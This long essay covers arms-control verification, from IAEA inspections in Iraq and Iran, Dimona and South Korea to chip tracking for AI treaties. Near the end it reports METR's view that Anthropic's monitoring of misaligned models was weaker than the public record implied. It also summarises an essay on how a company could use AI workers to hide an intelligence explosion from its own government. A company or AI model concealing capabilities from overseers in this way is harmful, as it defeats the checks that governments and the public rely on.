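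Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising never to make nuclear weapons. Members may use nuclear energy if they accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that a government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit those sites, measure the material and keep it under surveillance. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

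The method resembles a bank audit. An auditor who checks the cash against the ledger will notice if some is missing, but will not learn about a second vault that the bank left off its books. The nuclear equivalent is an undeclared facility, a site that a state has not reported even though an agreement requires it to.

Iraq's agreement covered all the nuclear material in the country, but routine inspections were limited to agreed points inside declared facilities. The standard agreement dates from the early 1970s, when countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, did not want foreigners moving freely through their plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection somewhere else, but before 1991 it had never used this power to look for a hidden plant. It had no satellites or spies of its own to help it decide where to look. Inspectors who checked only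 the data centers on a government's own list could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

Tuwaitha, southeast of Baghdad, was Iraq's main nuclear research center. After Israel bombed a reactor there in June 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and about 90 percent of weapons-grade uranium. Iraqi scientists did much of the early research at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. IAEA inspectors visited the same complex to count reactor fuel, and they counted it correctly. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found all of it in place.

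### What the war uncovered

American planners began the air war of January 1991 with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. Intelligence agencies had also missed most of the program, even though they were not confined to declared sites. One reason is that few analysts were looking for electromagnetic separation, Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the program, but none had given outsiders a usable account of it before the war.

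The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons program, but an Iraqi engineer who had reached American forces described the enrichment work. In late June, inspectors at a base near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment program in July. In September, a team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi troops held the team in a parking lot for four days.

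Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium, well below weapons grade, and estimates of how long it still needed to build a bomb range from about a year to several years. It later admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash program to build a single bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were counting, hoping to get far enough before anyone noticed. The bombing interrupted the work. The inspections had therefore not reliably protected even the declared material, since a government in a hurry could risk taking it after one visit and have months to work before the next.

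An insider exposed the program together with inspectors who could follow up on what he told them. Iraq admitted the inspectors only because it had lost a war.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA first used its existing powers more boldly. It accepted intelligence from member governments and began taking swabs, since enrichment leaves microscopic traces that are hard to clean away. It also changed the deadline for reporting a new plant. The old rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), normally required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so a government could legally build a whole enrichment plant before reporting it. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build.

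The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs.

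Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where the Protocol applies. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. This record is encouraging, but it can't include secret plants that haven't been found. The Protocol is also voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline it. Inspectors still need a reason to choose one building over another, and Baker notes that they depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies for this.

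### Weapons that no longer existed

Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programs soon afterward, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Iraq destroyed the weapons without inspectors present and kept incomplete records, so when it later told inspectors, mostly truthfully, that the weapons were gone, it had no good way to prove it.

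Iraq was also still lying about the past. Until July 1995 it denied ever having produced biological weapons, and it admitted doing so only after inspectors had shown that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the choice facing Iraq's leaders. The UN would lift its sanctions only once Iraq had disarmed. Revealing more about its weapons proved Iraq's earlier declarations false and made relief less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leaders mostly tried to admit what they thought foreigners already knew, then admitted more when new evidence turned up. Inspectors saw this pattern and came to treat each "full and final" declaration as a guide to how much Iraq thought they had discovered, so even a complete declaration would have looked like all the others.

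Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would reveal, led inspectors to a chicken farm where they said Kamel had hidden more than half a million pages of documents. They also admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed and that none of the other banned weapons remained. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days. American officials later cited his defection as proof that Iraq had deceived inspectors, but they rarely mentioned his claim that the weapons were gone, which became widely known only weeks before the 2003 invasion. They had some reason to doubt Kamel, who was a practiced liar, but he was right about this.

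### Officials who would not talk

Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but the Belfer Center notes that Iraqi officials continued to behave as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer attributes this partly to a principal-agent problem, in which a leader (the principal) has to act through subordinates (the agents) who have their own interests and know things the leader does not.

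An Iraqi official who had hidden documents on orders in 1991 might face punishment for still having them, or for handing over something that contradicted a minister, so it was safer to say as little as possible. In a talk description published by the University of Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer refers to disagreements within the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny. Inspectors naturally assumed that evasive officials were carrying out a policy, but some were just protecting themselves. After teaching people to keep quiet for decades, a government cannot easily order them to be candid, and it may not know what they are still hiding.

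Saddam may also have wanted some doubt to remain. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. Khrushchev had a similar reason for rejecting Open Skies. But Saddam's worry about Iran explains his refusal to admit inspectors between 1998 and 2002 better than his decision to let them back in. By then, even some of his own generals believed he still had the weapons.

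### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. In less than four months they carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical, biological and missile work and found no stockpiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. He added that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were fakes.

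Most of the remaining doubts concerned discrepancies in Iraq's records. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported the other 6,500 as unaccounted for. He did not claim that they existed, but Iraq had no records to settle the matter, and many people took "unaccounted for" to mean "hidden".

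Finding nothing did little to help Iraq because the secrecy that helps a guilty government hide weapons also makes it harder to clear an innocent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a country has banned weapons. If inspectors would find real weapons only half the time, finding nothing lowers that figure to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), or 67 percent. In an open country, where inspectors, reporters and employees together might expose real weapons 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers it to 17 percent.

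American and British forces invaded on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterward concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although soldiers did find old, corroded chemical shells. Iraqi secrecy explains only part of the mistake. Washington also treated weak evidence as strong and did not wait for the inspectors, whose findings were accurate.

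### Inspectors and spies

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was full of spies, and Western officials usually dismissed this as an excuse. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and borrowed staff, aircraft and equipment from governments. In the mid-1990s its inspectors began to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how Iraq was hiding things. This was arguably part of their job. But American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had taken over much of the eavesdropping and had used UNSCOM's presence to collect Iraqi military communications for itself, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that governments had also pressed for information on Saddam's whereabouts.

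In December 1998, hours after the inspectors left Iraq, American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, with targets that included the security organizations that protected Saddam. Nobody has shown publicly which targets were chosen using information gathered under UN cover, but an Iraqi official could reasonably have assumed that some were. Iraq's obstruction had begun in 1991, well before the eavesdropping, so spying cannot have been its original cause. But the spying gave Iraq a better argument for keeping inspectors out, and they stayed out for almost four years. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were employed by the UN itself.

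### Iran and the stronger rules

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a large nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. Iran was still under the 180-day rule and argued that it did not yet have to report the plant. But inspectors soon established that it had also carried out enrichment experiments it should have declared. Under pressure, Iran accepted the earlier reporting deadline and applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006.

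The second plant, Fordow, lies under a mountain near Qom. Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, a few days before the American, French and British leaders announced it publicly. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years, and Iran had probably found out.

Neither discovery is good evidence of how well the Protocol works, since Iran was not applying it on either occasion. The period from 2016 to early 2021 is a better test, because Iran was applying it again as part of a nuclear deal. Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, and over the next two years inspectors visited several places that Iran had never declared. Iran kept them out of two of these for months. Their swabs picked up traces of uranium, which Western officials suspect came from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog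 board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The inspectors of the 1980s had no such tip and no right to follow one up. Even so, the work that left the traces was probably more than fifteen years old when inspectors found them.

Iran stopped applying both the Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to pull all its inspectors out of Iran.

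They have seen very little since. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but the IAEA wrote in its June 2026 report that it had recently been able to check only the Bushehr power plant. It could not give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. It estimated that the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that this does not mean Iran has one. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They visited Bushehr again in September but did not visit any of the bombed sites.

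On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure. Later that month, Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

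Iran attributes the suspension to being under attack. American and Israeli forces struck it again from 28 February 2026, and Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threats from the American president. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said on 29 November that Iran would not allow inspections of the attacked sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that he maintained the suspension had nothing to do with secrecy.

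Iran has an obvious reason not to disclose the location of another facility after its declared ones were bombed, but fear of attack does not fully explain its secrecy. Iran dropped the Protocol four years before the first strikes and had been withholding answers about the undeclared sites since 2019. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. Apart from Bushehr, ten of the facilities that Iran closed to inspectors in the spring of 2026 were undamaged by the 2025 strikes. This does not show that Iran is building a bomb. Iraq's history suggests that Iran might refuse for the same reasons even if it had nothing further to hide.

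In February 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to go in and check, and Iran refused. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the enrichment plant Iran declared in June 2025 is in the same tunnels. As of mid-November the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

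## Secret programs in democracies

If closed societies keep secrets better because their citizens are afraid to talk, then secret programs in democracies should come out sooner, and citizens should be the ones who reveal them. Secret American biodefense research roughly fit this pattern in 2001, but Israel and South Korea kept nuclear secrets for much longer.

### Dimona and its visitors

In the late 1950s Israel began building a nuclear complex near Dimona with French help. The plans included a reactor and a six-story underground plant for extracting plutonium, the material for a bomb, from the reactor's used fuel. Very few people in either country knew about the plant. Israel has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not violate the treaty, but it repeatedly assured the United States that Dimona was peaceful.

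Israel's reactor stayed secret for about three years. Cohen and Burr (2015), who edit declassified records on the Israeli program, found that the US government learned of it in the summer of 1960 from an American corporate official talking to diplomats in Tel Aviv. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for research. American scientists visited it eight times between 1961 and 1969, mostly after President Kennedy insisted on regular inspections.

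*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how staff at Dimona spent weeks disguising the site before each visit. The visitors thought they were seeing a center for training Israelis in civilian nuclear technology. In 1965, the year Israel finished the underground plant, they reported no near-term possibility of a weapons program. By 1966, Israel was producing weapons-grade plutonium.

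Other Americans were closer to the truth. An intelligence report from December 1960 stated that the project included a separation plant, but later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, cannot explain why the earlier finding disappeared. They report that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, came back from a private trip in January 1965 convinced that Israel was already building nuclear weapons. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that sources in Tel Aviv believed the plant was finished or nearly so, and that Israel could assemble a bomb in six to eight weeks. The inspectors went back in April and wrote that no such plant existed. About a month later, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. Outsiders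 learned of this only in 2017, when a participant's testimony was published after his death.

The sources in Tel Aviv had been right about the plant when the inspectors who stood above it were wrong. In that sense, information did leak from an open society, but it reached only a few American officials, who doubted parts of it, and the plant remained a secret to the Israeli public.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona from 1976 to 1985, finally gave the public detailed evidence of Israel's nuclear weapons program. He took photographs inside the complex, and the London *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986, 21 years after Israel finished the plant. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel by ship. A court tried him in closed session and sentenced him to 18 years, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement.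 After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

Vanunu got a lawyer and was eventually released. But any Israeli technician who followed his case had good reason to keep quiet. Many Israelis also approved of the secret because they saw the bomb as protection against another Holocaust. Israel was much more closed on this subject than in general. Vanunu's disclosures also changed little. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir had reached a private understanding that Israel would not declare its weapons, and no American president since has acknowledged them.

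### South Korea's experiments

South Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but failed to report two small nuclear experiments. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes how researchers at the state atomic energy institute tried to separate a tiny amount of plutonium in Seoul in 1982. In 2000, at another site, they used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of 10 percent.

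The laser work stayed secret for four years and the plutonium work for about 22. South Korea was a military dictatorship in 1982, but it became a democracy in 1987, and for the next decade no scientist or journalist exposed the plutonium experiment. Inspectors found the first sign of it in November 1997, when swabs from the Seoul laboratory picked up two particles containing plutonium. The agency asked about them two years later, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the result.

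The government also twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser research center, in December 2002 and April 2003, and maintained that the research there used no nuclear material. It disclosed the truth on 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had taken effect in the country that February. Openness did help with an older enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981, which the agency asked about because of information in public sources.

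South Korea said that its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the scientists' institute did not tell its ministry about the laser experiment until June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount of uranium. If so, officials in a democracy denied the work in 2003 without knowing about it, much as Soviet diplomats defended Biopreparat without knowing what it did.

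Only about 14 scientists took part in the laser experiments. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of exposing the experiments, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13 percent. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and is a hundred times higher than the one in the earlier examples. A team this small can probably keep a secret even where people are fairly free to talk.

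The IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the work had continued (IAEA, 2004). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objected that South Korea had admitted to everything the agency had found Iran doing up to 2003, while only Iran remained under investigation. The experiments were similar, but Iran had also been building a large enrichment plant, and South Korea, once it came forward, let inspectors interview its scientists, take samples and seal the equipment.

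### The American biodefense projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret American projects on germ weapons. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, leaving out the fuse and other parts. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Both projects used only harmless substitutes for germs. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, in order to test the American vaccine against it.

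The oldest project had begun in 1997, so the secret lasted about four years. It ended when current and former officials told reporters about the projects, some of them because they were worried about the work. Former officials said that the Pentagon never told the White House about the factory and that nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects. The CIA, however, insisted that it had informed National Security Council staff and the congressional oversight committees about its own projects.

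Whether the bomb model complied with the Biological Weapons Convention is a close question. Government lawyers concluded that it did, because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever its purpose. The treaty's wording partly supports this argument, since the exception for "protective" purposes appears in the clause on germs but not in the clause on weapons. But the weapons clause covers only devices designed for hostile use, and the CIA could say that it had designed its model for testing. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the government lawyers' reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty,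 thought the secret research foolish but not illegal.

None of these projects was comparable to Biopreparat, which was preparing weapons for use in war, but an outsider would have had trouble telling that from the projects themselves. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country that did such work. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg similarly asks how Washington can decide that another country's research is offensive, when American policy since 1969 has allowed research into the offensive side of germ warfare where defense requires it. In 2002, Washington accused Cuba of an offensive research "effort" without publishing any evidence. Leitenberg found that, in practice, people judge research by what they already believe about the country doing it, which makes the judgment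 circular.

The disclosures came weeks after the United States had rejected the draft inspection protocol. Officials told the Times that a significant reason was to keep such projects secret. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied this but said the protocol would have made biodefense very hard. The draft would probably have given inspectors access to the Ohio laboratory where the anthrax work was planned. American officials feared that inspections would show enemies where the country was most vulnerable, much as Khrushchev had feared for the Soviet Union in 1955.

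### False evidence for Moscow

The United States was telling the truth when it said it had given up germ weapons, but part of its own government told Moscow otherwise. According to Leitenberg, from about 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ weapons research. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, the false information also included the claim that the United States was still running a covert offensive program.

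Other American agencies did not know about the operation. According to CISSM's lecture slides, the FBI mentioned it at a State Department briefing in mid-1971. One participant alerted the National Security Council, which had the operation stopped. Nobody has established whether Moscow ever received a correction.

The Soviet leadership approved the program's huge expansion at the end of that year, and the timing suggests that the deception may have contributed to the decision. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. According to the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program.

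Leitenberg later concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. None of the available Politburo documents mentions it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so this is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. His interviews are stronger evidence. No informant had heard of the operation, and no account of the scientists' memorandum or the Central Committee's decision refers to it. Contrary evidence could still come from the papers of 1971, which remain secret, or from the few intelligence officers who would have handled such reports. The deception probably did not cause the expansion, though it may have made the program's supporters more confident.

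Soviet officials had believed in an American threat before. Zilinskas cites a top secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American biological weapons program, which was real at the time. Two years later the Americans ended it and let the foreign press watch as they destroyed the weapons. Soviet officials could read about this in Western newspapers, but they were used to a controlled press, and a secret report from a trusted spy must have looked more reliable to them. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American program, but that would not have proved much to officials who were hiding their own program behind a pesticide factory.

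### What American AI companies and Washington disclose

A foreign official trying to judge American AI work in 2026 has plenty to read, but the companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic, a leading developer, issued a risk report covering its position as of 15 July 2026. The company disclosed that it used its most capable model only internally, and that this model was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5.

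Readers cannot tell from a published report what a company left out, so some companies let outsiders see more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models (METR (2026)). It also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. A foreign government that trusted METR could learn something from that statement.

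*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October 2026 review of the July report, shows what redactions can hide. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples missing from the public version.

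That month Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Embedded evaluators are harder to fool than the scientists who visited Dimona, because a company cannot spend weeks preparing for each day they are there. But the companies invited them to study the safety of AI models, not to look for hidden projects.

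The government has been less forthcoming. By August 2026 it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

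The White House withheld all 30 records on its AI framework, but the government provided an index of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records total 60 pages and include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. No Soviet citizen could have sued for the decree that set up Biopreparat, let alone received its date and page count. A foreign government still cannot learn from the index what American companies have agreed to.

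### Could a Western company hide rapid progress?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay apparently from 2025, argues that a private AI company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. The company might do this to avoid provoking competitors, to keep foreign spies away, or to prevent its own government from shutting it down or taking it over.

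The essay argues that AI systems would do most of the work in a secret program, in response to the usual objection that hundreds of employees would know about it. AI systems cannot leave or call a reporter, and the company can record everything they do, so a few senior researchers might direct thousands of them. Far fewer people could then expose the secret, as at Biopreparat.

Money and computing power are harder to hide. The essay's main guess is a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, which investors might provide if the company kept selling weaker models. Data centers are visible from space, but those running secret research look much like those serving customers. An employee who raised the alarm might sound like another person exaggerating what AI can do. A commenter replied that internal logs or research papers would make the claim credible, and the author became somewhat more hopeful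 about whistleblowers.

The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible. Companies have had strong reasons to release their best models quickly because they need customers and investors. Anthropic's July report described only a small gap between its internal model and Mythos 5, but a Chinese official would have to trust Anthropic or METR about the size of that gap.

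## Could a member state hide chips and data centers?

Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. A secret AI program might need far fewer, but it would need a lot of hardware. Developers train and run their largest AI models on specialized chips, which fill whole buildings, draw as much electricity as a city and give off heat that cooling equipment has to remove. To keep such a program secret from its partners, a government would have to hide all this or lie about its purpose.

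Analysts measure compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Some newer chips count as two or more.

### Following the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people until they know how to build it safely. It has drafted an international agreement to do this, and one of its researchers has explained how members might catch cheating. The plan depends mainly on the small number of companies that can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the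 special memory that AI chips need.

Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production and confirm that defective parts are scrapped. They could then follow the finished chips to declared data centers. Nuclear inspectors track uranium in much the same way, but they can also swab for traces of nuclear material, as they did in South Korea. No comparable test would show that an empty hall had once held AI chips.

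*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chip production, while there are hundreds of large data centers. Ordinary computing uses more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity, so inspectors searching for AI would spend most of their time in buildings that do no AI work. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, so their owners would not want foreign inspectors inside.

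Chip tracking works best for chips that leave the factory after an agreement begins. For the millions already in use, inspectors would start from each government's own declaration and would need some way to tell whether it was complete. Melman acknowledged the same gap for existing weapons.

The supply chain is also becoming less narrow because China is building its own. Chinese chipmakers keep their records in China, where the government decides who may read them. Foreign suppliers, meanwhile, have not always known who their customers were. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that processors are built from, in violation of American export controls. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that Huawei makes a growing share of the processors the Chinese military uses, although the military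 still buys Nvidia chips. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of its supply, and an agreement will depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

### Chips that have already disappeared

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have been getting around them. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

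Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so the totals are estimates. Epoch AI made one estimate from outside China by adding up the chips that court cases and press reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then guessed that such reports cover 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians of the two estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000.

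The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from another think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 alone between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of chips.

None of this smuggling violated a treaty. China never agreed to the American export controls, and selling the chips is legal inside China. Dealers there advertise openly, and in 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 and spoke to 25. A government that was hiding chips from its treaty partners would not allow this advertising, so a secret program could be harder to find than the smuggling has been. But the smugglers did not have to get past inspectors in China. The estimate is therefore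 a poor guide to how much China would hide under an agreement. It better shows how little outsiders know about where the chips are today, since the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

Supplier records can narrow this uncertainty when someone compares them with a count on site. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, but the comparison gave investigators a discrepancy to investigate. It was possible only because Nvidia could count the chips in the data centers. A single visit is not enough, because someone can move the chips afterward. A $120 million order from a Chinese customer was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still lists it among the smuggling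 cases.

The people who keep the records may also be breaking the rules. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling advanced AI servers to Chinese customers. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that American officials had found gaps in the company's checks on its customers. In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Even if all these accusations proved false, a company that makes money from each sale would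 be an awkward choice as a treaty's main source of information.

Chips can also pass through several countries before they disappear. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving companies that looked legitimate and shipments through Southeast Asia. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese customers can also generally rent computing power in foreign data centers legally. Epoch AI's estimate leaves this out, as would an agreement that covered only chips on each member's own territory.

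Even a closed state produces some evidence against itself. China's own records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese military also publishes many of its purchasing documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of them, some of which show the military acquiring advanced American chips. Large bureaucracies need paperwork to function, but Moscow kept the paperwork of Soviet institutes secret, and Beijing could do the same for a program it really wanted to hide.

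### Looking for the buildings

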